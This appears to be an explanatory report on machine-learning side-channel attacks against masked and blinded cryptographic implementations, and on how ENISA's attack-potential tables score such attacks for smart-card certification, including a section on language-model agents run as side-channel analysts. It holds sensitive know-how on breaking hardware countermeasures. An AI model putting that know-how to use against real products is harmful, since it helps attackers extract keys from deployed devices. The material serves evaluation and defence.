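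ENISA draws the same contrast in its guidance for laboratories. The February 2025 text of its attack-potential document states that template attacks become less effective, or even ineffective, when the leakage does not fit a Gaussian distribution, whereas machine-learning attacks make no assumption about the distribution and classify the raw data directly. It also states that machine-learning attacks can defeat implementations that resist non-profiled attacks, including higher-order ones. The document cites no experiment for this, but European laboratories have to work with it. Version 2 applies from 16 December 2025, according to ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024).

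For some years, researchers struggled to check such claims. Many early papers reported how well their networks performed without disclosing the settings, so others could neither reproduce the results nor generalize from them. Benadjila, Prouff and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Deep learning for side-channel analysis and introduction to ASCAD database*. They studied how to choose the settings, tested their choices on a masked AES implementation and discussed how the networks relate to template attacks. The ASCAD database gave other researchers a common set of traces on which to compare attacks, though success on these traces is little evidence of how an attack would perform against a product with different countermeasures.

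### Alignment

Correlation and template attacks compare the same point in time across many traces, and countermeasures such as timing jitter and shuffling rely on this. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the sixteenfold drop in correlation that Tillich and Herbst obtained by shuffling means a plain attack needs roughly 256 times as many traces.

A network can avoid part of this loss. During training it receives the same pattern at many positions, and it can learn to respond to the pattern wherever it appears. In *Deep Learning Mitigates but Does Not Annihilate the Need of Aligned Traces*, Zhou and Standaert accept earlier findings that networks tolerate misalignment remarkably well, and ask whether attackers still benefit from aligning the traces first. In their case studies, which covered the transport of a key and the AES S-box, alignment still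 helped and was sometimes necessary for an efficient attack. Jitter therefore still makes a deep-learning attack harder, but a designer can't assume that it hinders the attack as much as it would a correlation attack.

### Choosing and combining points

Most points in a trace have nothing to do with the secret. The Gaussian formula needs a covariance matrix that covers every pair of points, and this matrix is usable only if it is estimated from more traces than there are points. With a thousand traces per template, the analyst has to choose a small set of points first. Masking makes the choice harder because the attacker needs points that together give information about every share, and a 62,500-point trace contains about 40 trillion sets of three points.

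Two contests run alongside CHES, a leading conference on cryptographic hardware, tested how much of this work learning can take over. The 2018 contest was titled "Deep learning vs. classic profiling". *CHES 2018 Side Channel Contest CTF* (Gohr, Jacob and Schindler, 2019) describes the BSI team's winning attack on masked AES. The attack solved the harder of two challenges with two to five traces, far fewer than the contest supplied, and beat every classical and deep-learning attack the team tried.

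BSI credits the winning entry in the CHES 2018 AES challenge to a neural network, but the team's own paper, *Efficient Solutions of the CHES 2018 AES Challenge* (Gohr, Jacob and Schindler, 2020), describes it as essentially a linear classifier, which gives each point in the trace a weight and adds up the results. The classifier estimated the number of 1s in each byte of the round keys. AES derives these keys from the main key by fixed rules, so the counts constrain one another, and a logic solver could search for a key that fitted them. The team also corrected some errors in the estimates.

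The neural network improved on the linear method, which had already broken the target. In the part of the contest that used an unknown device, the network could recover the key from a single trace. An attacker willing to run the solver for about 100 hours of processor time could expect to succeed roughly 70% of the time.

The 2018 results are weaker evidence against masking than they might seem. *Dissecting the CHES 2018 AES Challenge* (Damm, Freud and Klein, 2019) points out that the winners estimated values in the unmasked key schedule, the part of AES that produces the round keys, so their attack bypassed the masks. Damm, Freud and Klein re-examined the target because laboratories commonly use template attacks. They found that these attacks also suited the target, and they attributed more of the difficulty to the search for the key.

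The 2020 contest offered no such shortcut. Its target was software running Clyde, a cipher for small devices. The software split every secret value into three, four, six or eight shares, using fresh random masks in each run. For each version, contestants received the source code and 200,000 training traces with the keys and their shares. To break a version, an attack had to rank the correct key, on average, among the first 2³² candidates (about four billion), few enough for a computer to try one by one. BSI's team won every prize awarded, but no other team submitted an entry.

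Gohr, Laus and Schindler (2022), in *Breaking Masked Implementations of the Clyde-Cipher by Means of Side-Channel Analysis*, later measured how many traces the attack needs. They compared it with a classical attack from Bronchain and Standaert's *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms* (2021) that uses detailed design knowledge. In the first and last columns below, the correct key was among the first 2³² candidates in at least half of the runs. The middle column uses the average rank, as the contest did, which a few bad runs can raise considerably.

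| Shares | Learned attack, median | Learned attack, contest rule | Classical attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 20–30 | 50 |
| 4 | 105 | about 200 | 120 |
| 6 | 3,000 | about 4,000 | 1,100 |
| 8 | 35,000 | about 70,000 | 12,000 |

With three shares, the network needed half as many traces as the classical attack, but with six or eight it needed almost three times as many. Gohr and his co-authors consider it unclear how much of this gap would remain after further work on both attacks. Their eight-share network was probably still improving when they stopped training it after almost two weeks on one graphics card. The three-share network took about a day to train.

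They also tried profiled methods similar to the classical laboratory ones. In the three-share version, each of Clyde's 32 four-bit pieces depends on 12 bits of key shares and 4 bits of known input, which makes 65,536 cases. The training set supplies about three traces per case, far too few to estimate a joint distribution over the 50 points they wanted to use, so full template attacks were impractical. The *stochastic approach* avoids this problem by modelling the signal as a weighted sum of a few terms that the analyst chooses. With 50 hand-picked points, it recovered the easiest four-bit piece from about 50 traces but failed on the hardest pieces even with many traces.

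The team examined which parts of the trace influenced the network and found that it drew on a wide stretch, including, to their surprise, a later step that mixes bits across the whole cipher state. The classical methods they tried could not use that step because it involves too many unknown random bits, so an analyst choosing points by hand would have had little reason to include it.

The team still chose the intermediate value to attack, supplied its true shares for every training trace, and designed the calculation that turned predictions about shares into a ranking of keys. Their first networks did no better than guessing on some bits, and the team succeeded only after changing how they presented the answers during training. The experiment shows that a network can select points across a masked trace, but not that it can learn on its own how to combine unknown shares, because the training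 data contained the shares and a fixed formula combined them.

### Single traces and blinding

Masks and blinding both change values between runs, but blinding in RSA has a weakness that follows from its purpose. With exponent blinding, the chip replaces the private exponent d with

d′ = d + r·φ

where r is random and adding multiples of φ leaves the result unchanged. An attacker who compares many traces gains little, because each run uses a different string of bits. But an attacker who reads all of d′ from one trace doesn't need d, since d′ works equally well as a private key.

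Blinding the message doesn't prevent this either. It hides the number the chip operates on, but the attacker needs to recognise which operation the chip performs at each step. In a simple square-and-multiply program, an attacker whose network can distinguish squarings from multiplications can recover the exponent without knowing their inputs. If the sequence of operations is the same for every exponent, the attacker has to find subtler differences.

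ENISA outlines an attack in which the attacker first trains a network on blocks of modular arithmetic, then uses it to identify the operations in a single trace of an exponentiation. For this reason, ENISA calls machine-learning attacks particularly suited to public-key algorithms such as RSA. It considers higher-order differential attacks very difficult to extend to these algorithms, because blinding transforms the values differently from ordinary masking.

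With only one trace, the attacker cannot average out mistakes. Suppose a network reads each bit of a 2,048-bit exponent correctly with 99.9% probability, independently of the others. It gets every bit right about 13% of the time and makes two mistakes on average. Trying every pair of positions takes about 2.1 million attempts, which is easy. At 99% accuracy there are about 20 mistakes, and trying every set of 20 positions would take about 2¹⁵⁹ attempts. The attack then works only if the attacker can also use the network's probabilities to tell which bits are doubtful. ENISA similarly notes that a partly successful side-channel attack can be dangerous if the attacker can search for the rest of the key.

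Less evidence has been published for this part of ENISA's description than for attacks on masked ciphers. BSI observes that the vast majority of machine-learning work has dealt with symmetric ciphers, and that very few or no results exist for public-key and post-quantum methods. At least one learned attack on a protected RSA implementation has appeared, but BSI considered the gap large enough to start a project on it. The project also examines whether learned attacks are better or worse than classical ones in certain respects.

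### Noise, shares and data

A network cannot recover information that noise has buried, and masking multiplies the effect of noise. If an attacker identifies each share of a bit correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability of getting the secret bit right from one trace with d shares is:

½ + ½(2p − 1)ᵈ

With p at 90%, this gives about 76% for three shares and 58% for eight, and each extra share multiplies the number of traces needed by about 1.6. If more noise lowers p to 60%, the result is 50.4% for three shares and about 50.0001% for eight, and each extra share multiplies the number of traces needed by 25.

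A large number of shares is a poor defence on a chip with little noise. Bronchain and Standaert found so little noise in the Cortex-M0, a common processor, that masking was close to ineffective. On the contest target, each extra share still multiplied the median number of traces the learned attack needed by about four on average. If that rate continued, an attack on 12 shares would need more than ten million traces. Gohr and colleagues likewise expect that adding shares would eventually protect against attacks like theirs, but would make the implementation slower and use more computing resources.

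The attack also depended on training data that few outsiders could collect. All 200,000 traces came with the random masks the chip had used, which a finished product does not normally reveal. Many published experiments make the task even easier. *Mind the Portability* (2020) notes that much of the research trains and attacks on the same device, although a real attacker would have to use the model on a different one.

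Learned attacks still require expertise. The analyst no longer has to specify a distribution or pick every point, but has to find settings with which training works. According to *A Deep Dive*, one attack in SCAAML, Google's public software for learned attacks, uses the best of more than 1,000 networks that its developers tried on a simple AES implementation. BSI's view is that learning works best together with expert knowledge. This fits its own contest entries, which relied on a logic solver in 2018 and a hand-designed key ranking in 2020. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023) attributes the high cost of side-channel assessments mainly to the effort of adapting an attack to each new target, and proposes automated attacks that chip designers could run during development.

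## Attack potential, the Common Criteria score for attacker effort

A learned attack saves the analyst some work, but someone still has to collect training traces, pay for equipment and find settings that work. To score this kind of effort under Common Criteria, a laboratory that finds a successful attack assigns points for the time, skill, information, product samples and equipment an attacker would need, then adds them up. A higher total means a harder attack. A product passes AVA_VAN.5 only if no practical attack on it scores less than 31.

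The points below come from version 2 of the attack-potential document, which ENISA lists as the version in force. The wording comes from the text ENISA published after Europe's certification group endorsed it in March 2025.

### Creating an attack and repeating it

Smart-card evaluators score two phases of every attack separately. *Identification* is the work of creating the attack and demonstrating it on the product, and *exploitation* is repeating it on another copy of the product. The general Common Criteria method doesn't separate the two, but people who rely on smart-card certificates need the distinction because an attack that took months to create may take an afternoon to repeat once someone publishes the instructions.

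For exploitation, ENISA assumes that a second attacker has a script from the first, with step-by-step instructions, a list of equipment and the mathematical methods. This is a worst case, since rival criminal groups might not share their knowledge, but the assumption fits learned attacks well because anyone can copy a trained network. In the attack on RSA that ENISA outlines, training counts as part of identification, and the second attacker only has to measure the target and run the network.

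The laboratory can stop after recovering part of a key if it can show how an attacker would realistically find the rest. It often estimates the exploitation phase instead of performing it. If the first phase reveals a master key that all copies share, exploitation adds no points because the script can include the key.

### The points and the bands

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
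|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
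| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to copies of the product | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | No equipment | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard equipment | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialized equipment | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke equipment | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple pieces of bespoke equipment | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |
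| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

The expertise levels depend on how much the attacker has to work out alone. An expert can devise new attacks, implement an attack from a newly published paper or adapt a complex attack to a particular target or countermeasure. A proficient attacker follows an existing procedure and changes only the settings that the instructions describe in detail. If different steps need different levels, the highest applies to the whole attack. The "Multiple experts" level applies only if the attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

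The score for knowledge of the product depends on how well the developer protects that knowledge. The developer shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information is limited to particular teams within the developer's organisation. Critical information is limited to teams that strictly need it and has stronger physical protection. Only a few individuals have critical+ information.

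Access is the number of copies the attacker uses up or has to measure. It matters most for attacks that often destroy the chip, whereas side-channel measurements usually leave it intact. An attack counts as not practical if it needs more copies than a set limit, which depends on how many units the manufacturer plans to build. For a product with 20,000 units, the limit is 1,025 copies for identification and 248 for exploitation.

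The equipment rating depends mainly on purchase price. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialized equipment up to €200,000 and bespoke equipment more than that. The last factor in the score covers test devices with features that ordinary buyers don't get, such as a key the evaluator can set.

The total places the product in one of five bands:

| Total | The product resists attackers with this potential |
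|---|---|
| 31 or more | High |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 15 or less | No rating |

If any factor is "not practical", the product gets the High rating against that attack, whatever the other points are. ENISA judges this by whether the attack would finish in time to be useful, which depends on how the product works. An attack that takes a week to extract a card's own key is useless if the bank blocks lost cards within days, but one that takes a year may still be useful if the whole system shares the key. When a general figure is needed, ENISA suggests three to five years, about the lifetime of a generation of cards.

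An attack can take an expert with specialized equipment more than a month in each phase and still fall short of the 31-point threshold. If it needs only public information and fewer than ten copies of the product, it scores 5 + 5 + 3 for identification and 8 + 4 + 4 for exploitation, a total of 29, so the product fails. The product would pass only if the attack were harder in some other way, for example because it depended on protected information or a special test sample, or took longer than four months.

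### An invented example: from 32 points to 23

In an invented example, a laboratory finds a side-channel attack on a card. To create the attack, an expert needs more than a month, sensitive design documents, between 10 and 30 cards and specialized equipment. To repeat it, an expert needs less than a month and similar equipment. After researchers publish tools that automate much of the analysis, a proficient attacker can create the attack in under a month and repeat it in under a week.

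| Factor | Identification, before | Exploitation, before | Identification, after | Exploitation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 13 | 10 |

The first attack scores 32, which meets AVA_VAN.5. The second scores 23, which puts the unchanged card in the Enhanced-Basic band, two below High. The attacker still needs the design documents, the cards and the equipment.

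Any one of the four changes would be enough for the card to fail, because the original total was only one point above the limit and each change removes two or three. If the tools only saved time in the identification phase, the total would be 30. With all four changes, the total is 23. If the tools also made the sensitive documents unnecessary, it would drop to 19, which is in the Basic band.

Learned attacks can also shift effort from one phase to the other. Tillich and Herbst's attack on a card with masking and shuffling needed 134 hours of measurement. That falls under "less than a week" and would score 4 points for exploitation. A profiled attack can move most of the measuring to a training device. If that reduced the exploitation phase of the invented attack from weeks to less than an hour, the original total would fall from 32 to 26, even if exploitation still required an expert.

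### Graphics cards, software and mature attacks

ENISA lists a high-end graphics card as standard equipment, in the same class as an ordinary PC or a low-end oscilloscope. This classification doesn't change the total for many learned attacks, because only the highest equipment class normally counts. High-end oscilloscopes and workstations for recording electromagnetic signals are specialized, so an attack that needs either scores 3 and 4 points for equipment, whatever hardware does the computing. The graphics card's classification matters when the attacker can also measure with standard equipment, because equipment then scores 1 and 2 points, a total of four fewer.

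Software can also count as equipment. If the attacker had to develop complex analysis software that isn't for sale, the laboratory may rate the software as bespoke equipment or count the time and expertise spent developing it. Either way, the software adds no further points in exploitation. Tools that anyone can download count as standard equipment, so publishing a learned attack as working code can lower its score more than describing it in a paper. An attacker who has only the paper must still implement the attack, which ENISA treats as work for an expert.

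A laboratory may have automated tools that outsiders lack. ENISA tells laboratories to rate an attack by how difficult it would be for someone outside the laboratory, so an attack doesn't lose points just because the evaluators have automated it.

When an attack is new, the time and expertise spent developing it count towards identification. The certification body later sets a date after which they no longer count. Under EUCC, the certification bodies agree on this date. The February 2024 document on which ENISA based its text calls an attack "mature" from that point. If a team needed two months to develop a method and ten days to apply it to a particular card, the time score for identification would be 5 before the date and 3 after it, when only the ten days count.

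The work of adapting a mature method to the product still counts towards the score. If an evaluator has to modify analysis software for the target, that work earns points for time, expertise and whatever else it requires. For a learned attack, this includes collecting training data and finding settings. Under the maturity rule, inventing learned attacks earns no points after the certification body's date. A tool that adapts itself to new targets would remove much of the remaining effort.

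### Three months for the laboratory

An attacker can take a year, but laboratories have only one to three person-months for testing. The score has to reflect how long a complete attack would take, so laboratories extrapolate from the testing they can do.

Evaluators may use the "over four months" row only if well-understood measurements support the estimate, not on the basis of intuition or a lucky success. Suppose a laboratory breaks a card in one day with a countermeasure switched off, and finds that the countermeasure reduces the correlation between prediction and signal by a factor of 15. The number of traces needed grows with the square of that factor, so the full attack should take about 225 days, which would justify the row. If the developer challenges a well-founded estimate, the laboratory has to run extra tests, and the time for these is added to the original schedule.

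Extrapolating a learned attack is harder, because its success may not improve smoothly with the amount of data. In one experiment from *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning*, a network began to work against the strongest countermeasure only after training on about 110,000 traces. An evaluator who stopped at 100,000 would have seen almost no success and had no trend to extrapolate. The time limit is therefore a bigger problem for learned attacks than for correlation attacks, though it applies to both.

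### Google's automated attack

The experiment was part of a Google team's broader test of automation. The team built a system called GPAM to handle different ciphers and countermeasures without redesign. They tested it mainly on ECDSA, a standard signature method based on elliptic curves. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number. An attacker who learns the first few bits of that number for enough signatures can calculate the private key.

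The targets were four implementations on a commercial microcontroller with dedicated cryptographic hardware. One was protected only by its constant running time, and GPAM recovered every byte it was tested on. The other three split the secret number in different ways. The team trained GPAM on one chip and attacked another of the same type.

| Protection | First byte read correctly | First four bits read correctly | Private key recovered |
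|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.4% | 6.25% | No |
| Additive masking | 78.8% | 94.8% | Yes |
| Multiplicative masking | 66.2% | 96.4% | Yes |
| Both combined | 8.6% | 71.9% | Yes |

The last step of the attack needs about 80 signatures with almost no prediction errors. At 96.4% accuracy, 80 signatures picked at random are all correct about 5% of the time. At 71.9%, that happens about once in 300 billion attempts. The team recovered the key from roughly 7,800 signatures for each implementation by favouring those for which the network's confidence was highest. The final calculation took minutes.

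Training took between 1 and 150 hours on a single graphics card. Finding settings for a separate AES target took 29 days of computation on such cards, or less than four days on a rented server with eight of them, at a cost of under $2,500 in 2023. The team argues that this costs much less than paying specialists to prepare traces and adjust an attack by hand. Measurement took longer, with several weeks to months needed to collect each of the training sets for the four signature implementations, which contained between 57,000 and 195,000 traces.

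GPAM did not match strong existing attacks by specialists. On a published AES implementation with masking and shuffling, it needed about 80 traces, compared with 60 for an earlier attack that relied on careful manual preparation. In a 2023 contest on masked AES hardware, it found leakage in both targets but didn't recover either key with the number of traces the best entries used. For one target, the remaining key search would have been at least four times as large as the contest allowed. The team says general systems complement expert attacks but don't replace them.

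The attacker in the main experiments also had a large advantage, because during training the team gave GPAM the random masks that the chip had used and specified how they related to the secret. Without the masks, GPAM did no better than guessing against additive masking. It still recovered the key under multiplicative masking, where it predicted 22.8% of first bytes correctly. The team chose to provide the masks because a chip designer or certification laboratory would have similar access. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that automation can save work for an evaluator than for an outsider. All four targets were research implementations, not certified products.

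A rough, unofficial score shows how much the result depends on the attacker's expertise. Suppose the same attack worked on a product. Identification would score 5 for taking more than a month and 3 for a high-end oscilloscope. Exploitation would score 4 for time, since recording 8,000 signatures at the team's pace takes days, and 4 for equipment. If the training device that reveals its masks scores the maximum of 9 and everything else is public, the subtotal is 25. The product would then pass with 34 points if the attack requires an expert, which adds 9, but fail with 29 if a proficient attacker is enough, which adds 4.

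The laboratory would have to decide whether the attack requires a proficient attacker or an expert. Google released its models and data, and the system tunes itself, which suggests that a proficient attacker could carry it out. But the user has to understand the countermeasure well enough to describe it to the system, and may have to adapt the measurements. If either step requires an expert, the whole attack scores as an expert's, even though the analysis is automated.

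### AI agents as analysts

Someone using GPAM still has to plan the attack, write code around it and interpret the results. AI agents, which are language models that can run software and respond to its output, might also take over this work. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, states that they lower both the expertise and the cost that side-channel attacks require. The example it gives is AgentSCA, a framework it dates to 2023. This is little evidence for a general claim, and direct experiments are more informative.

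Waligóra (2025), in *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, connected two versions of GPT-4 to a real microcontroller and a board for measuring its power consumption, to attack three widely used AES libraries without side-channel protection. The models could compile code, record traces and call a fast correlation routine, but saw no example of a complete attack. The newer version, from May 2024, successfully attacked encryption in all three libraries without any examples, but needed a hint about the code to attack decryption in two of them. The older version, from November 2023, needed ready-made lookup tables for encryption and could not finish those two decryption attacks in one session. In one successful run, the tools took about 12 seconds in total to compile the code, record 200 traces and find the first key byte.

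These attacks have a low score to begin with, because a correlation attack on unprotected AES follows a textbook procedure that a proficient attacker can already carry out. An agent that lets a layman do it lowers the score by at most four points, and the target would never have reached AVA_VAN.5 anyway. The result still matters for the trend, because a model from 2024 did most of the work that Waligóra expected of a trained analyst, and its limits are weak evidence about what current models can't do.

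Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCA-GPT*, automated a laboratory's routine work. Their agent takes one plain-language instruction and carries out an assessment under standards such as ISO/IEC 17825, covering timing, simple power analysis and differential power analysis. For each test, it reports a verdict, the applicable clause and the supporting numbers. In the September 2026 revision, they tested it with three language models on 13 sets of measurements from smart cards, microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips. It succeeded in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, and took 253 seconds on average.

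The agent never succeeded without the team's additions, which were a collection of specialised analysis tools and a knowledge base built from 155 documents. Expertise was still necessary, but experts supplied it once, in a form that others can reuse. ENISA's definition of a proficient attacker describes someone who works with this kind of prepared procedure. However, the agent applied fixed tests to existing measurements, whereas an AVA_VAN.5 laboratory has to find the best attack on an unfamiliar product.

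*Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that task. The paper's agent examined an AES circuit on a reprogrammable chip that computes all rounds at once, so that activity from the other rounds hides the signal. Standard correlation analysis gave a statistically insignificant correlation of about 0.11. The agent then switched to another method and reached correlations above 0.318 for all 16 bytes. An agent that can change its approach after a failure is doing some of what ENISA reserves for experts. But the paper reports correlations, not a recovered key, and the circuit relied on its own noise for protection, so the result is weak evidence about products with several tested countermeasures.

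Cryptanalysis, a neighbouring field, provides stronger evidence of expert-level analysis. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to break the mathematical designs of ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. Of 49 schemes with known practical attacks, the models broke between 65% and 86%. They also found attacks that appear to be new, including one that recovers the full key of SpoC, a candidate in an American standards competition. Until recently, only a small community of specialists did such work. However, a computer can check an attack on a design immediately, without any target hardware, while a side-channel agent may wait days for traces and then has to decide whether a failure comes from the chip, the measurements or the method.

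GlobalPlatform, an industry organisation that certifies secure chips and software, has begun to consider how AI agents affect scoring. It rates attacks with the same smart-card tables. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026), O'Donoghue, who chairs its attack experts' group, lists "Agentic AI" as a new topic under the time needed to find and exploit a vulnerability. The entry concerns software attacks and proposes no points. O'Donoghue also objects that the tables suit smart cards better than connected devices, which often have their own individual keys and for which the real danger is an attack that scales to many devices. Learned attacks raise a similar concern, since an attacker trains a network once and can then try it on every copy of the target.

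### What automation leaves to the attacker

The difficulty of measuring a finished card is the main reason to doubt that automation will reduce scores as far as in the invented example. Zhou and colleagues worked with existing measurements, and Waligóra gave the models a working test board and software to communicate with it. Google's chip sat on a board designed for power measurements and signalled when each operation began. An attacker with a finished card has none of this help, and ENISA notes that synchronising measurements is usually much easier on a special test sample.

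*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits its results in the same way. Its agent found 39 previously unreported ways for an iPhone app to observe activity elsewhere on the phone, and used such signals to identify, with 98.1% accuracy, which of 100 apps was open. All the measurements came from software on the phone. The paper states that power and electromagnetic attacks would require new measurement methods, noise models and feasibility checks.

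This argument is stronger for some factors than for others. An attack still scores 7 points for equipment as long as it needs a specialized oscilloscope or electromagnetic workstation. It also keeps many of its points for time if training requires weeks of recording, although agents could run the equipment overnight and shorten the analysis between sessions. The points for expertise are less secure because ENISA rates someone who can operate off-the-shelf equipment from its manual as proficient, and reserves the expert level for tools that can't be learned from a manual alone. Ordinary side-channel measurements could therefore require only a proficient attacker, while a card that needs an unusual setup would still require an expert.

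Automation also helps evaluators. If routine tests take minutes, a laboratory can spend more of its one to three person-months on attacks that need human judgement. It may find an easier attack that it would otherwise have missed, which lowers the product's score but makes the certificate more accurate.

Attack potential is supposed to fall when an attack becomes easier, so a falling score is not in itself a fault in the method. ENISA's levels allow for part of this without any change to the tables, because an attack that once needed an expert may need only a proficient attacker once the tools are public. ENISA also expects to update the tables as computing power grows and tools become cheaper, and the equipment prices are due for regular review. The smart-card document behind the tables had already reached version 2.9 in the May 2013 predecessor to ENISA's text.

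Revision takes time, however. Eurosmart (2024), an association of digital security companies, called the process for updating EUCC's document lists cumbersome. Version 2 became applicable nine months after the certification group endorsed it, while anyone can download a new attack tool the day it is released.

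## Access to a device for training

Anyone can download an attack tool, but its neural network must be trained on traces. Most learning-based attacks are supervised, so these traces must be labelled and come from a device whose secrets are known. A laboratory gets such a device from the manufacturer. How easily an outsider could get one can change the product's score by up to nine points, and under one exception it alone decides the rating.

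### What the laboratory receives

An *open sample* is a test device on which the evaluator can run chosen code or bypass countermeasures. For a bare chip, ENISA allows open samples that accept any test software and permit insecure firmware settings. The manufacturer may not alter the circuit, because results from a different circuit might not apply to the real one. For software on a certified chip, the evaluator may load test applications that leave out the software's countermeasures, but the chip's own protections stay on.

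A *sample with known secrets* keeps all its countermeasures, but the evaluator can set a key or PIN that nobody could set in normal use. The known values provide the labels for a profiled attack. They also save time, because an evaluator who knows the key can check the first few recovered bytes and estimate how long the rest would take.

Laboratories can't routinely request special samples. The laboratory has to describe the attack it has in mind, explain how it would work without the samples, and estimate the score with and without them. The certification body and the developer then have to agree.

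The points for special samples reflect how well the developer guards them from outsiders. Lending them to the laboratory doesn't change the level.

| Level | Points | Open samples | Samples with known secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | The developer delivers them without controls | Anyone can find the secret |
| Restricted | 2 | Other companies can get them under a non-disclosure agreement | People who have signed such an agreement can get the secret |
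| Sensitive | 5 | Few exist, and they leave the developer only under a specific contract | Only clearly identified teams or devices hold the secret |
| Critical | 9 | They never leave the developer | Only a few people or devices at the developer hold the secret |
| Not practical | – | Does not apply | Even the developer cannot learn the secret |

A key that a chip generates internally and never releases belongs in the last row. ENISA considers open samples the more powerful kind because they might expose even such a key. The points count only towards identification, since anyone who repeats the attack must use an ordinary copy of the product.

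If a laboratory learns something from an open sample in one evaluation and uses it in another, the points for that sample also count in the second evaluation. The same should apply to a network that the laboratory trained on an open sample of a similar product.

### Two calculations and an exception

When an attack relies on special samples, the laboratory calculates two point totals. The first estimates the effort for an attacker who has no such samples. The second counts the laboratory's own work, as if it had completed the whole attack, and adds the points for the samples. The lower total normally becomes the rating. ENISA expects the two to be close and asks for further analysis if they are not.

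The invented card from the discussion of attack potential scored 23 after new tools made the attack easier, with no points for special samples. If the attack also needs a special sample and nothing else changes, the total depends on how well the developer protects those samples:

| Protection of the samples | Total | Resists attackers with this potential |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 23 | Enhanced-Basic |
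| Restricted | 25 | Moderate |
| Sensitive | 28 | Moderate |
| Critical | 32 | High |

Only critical samples bring the card back to the High band, which starts at 31. The card can still fail if another attack scores below 31, because the lower total counts. For example, an attacker without special samples might use a slower non-profiled attack that takes more than a month to create and more than a month to repeat. The extra time adds 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation to the original 23, so the card fails with 29.

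The exception applies if the attack is impractical without the special samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally asserts that users of devices in the field cannot access the function that the laboratory used. The laboratory then discards the calculation that includes the samples and rates the attack "not practical", which gives the product a High rating against it. If the developer later changes the assertion, the product has to be reassessed.

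This matters especially for learned attacks, which ENISA's procedure for supervised learning describes as impractical if the attacker cannot carry out the learning phase. The first condition is therefore easy to meet if training requires an open sample, unless another kind of attack would work.

Suppose the developer of the invented card shares its open samples under non-disclosure agreements, and no practical attack exists without those samples. The card gets the High rating if the developer makes the assertion, but otherwise the lower total of 25 stands and the card fails. Because the result depends on the developer's assertion, it is worth checking how often outsiders really lack a training device.

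### Sibling products

A manufacturer may sell similar technology in several products with different security needs. ENISA calls a product a *sibling product* if it is available in the field and shares relevant features with the target of evaluation, but has fewer active countermeasures or more functions. An attacker might buy one and use it in place of an open sample. EUCLEAK, an attack disclosed in 2024 on certified security chips, used a related product this way.

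When a laboratory uses a feature of an open sample, the developer must analyse whether a sibling product offers the same feature. If one does, the laboratory adjusts the sample's rating to reflect how easily an attacker could get the sibling. A sibling on open sale still counts as restricted, with 2 points, if it isn't publicly known that it can replace the open sample. The points account for the effort of discovering this.

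For the invented card, such a sibling would reduce the total from 32 to 25, even if the developer never released an open sample. Once somebody published the substitution, the total would presumably drop by the remaining 2 points too. The developer is in the best position to identify siblings because it knows which products share a circuit or a software library, but it also has a commercial reason not to find any.

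### Products that accept their owner's keys

A security token or programmable card may let its owner import a key. An attacker can then train without a sibling device by buying a second copy, loading a known key and recording traces. If a product's normal configuration gives the laboratory full control of the input and output data, ENISA does not count it as a sample with known secrets, so the attack gets no points for samples. The exception can't apply either, because it covers only training that requires a special sample.

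On cards that accept new applications, installing test code requires the loading keys. ENISA rates these keys in the same way as special samples. The laboratory treats the keys as public unless the product's documents explicitly explain how the developer manages them.

An attacker might not need a second copy of the device. If a token uses the same circuit to process a key its owner chose and a key its owner cannot read, the owner could train a network on the first key and then attack the second. *Mind the Portability* describes a similar threat on shared computers, where a malicious user profiles a cryptographic library by running it with known data, then attacks while another user's program runs. When the paper's experiments changed the key but kept the same unprotected chip, the best networks still needed only three traces from the target.

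Choosing the key does not reveal the random masks, however. Google's automated system needed the masks to break additive masking, but not multiplicative masking. A device that lets its owner set keys is therefore useful for training, but it may be much less useful than one that also reveals its masks.

### Differences between copies of a chip

Two chips of the same model differ physically, and so do two measuring setups. A network can therefore learn details of its training device that do not hold for the target. Researchers call this the *portability* problem.

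*Mind the Portability* tested it on four copies of an 8-bit microcontroller running AES without countermeasures. The table shows how many traces from the target the best networks needed to find a key byte.

| Training device and target | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| Same device, same key | 3 |
| Same device, different key | 3 |
| Different device, same key | 7 or more |
| Different device, different key | Just over 60 |

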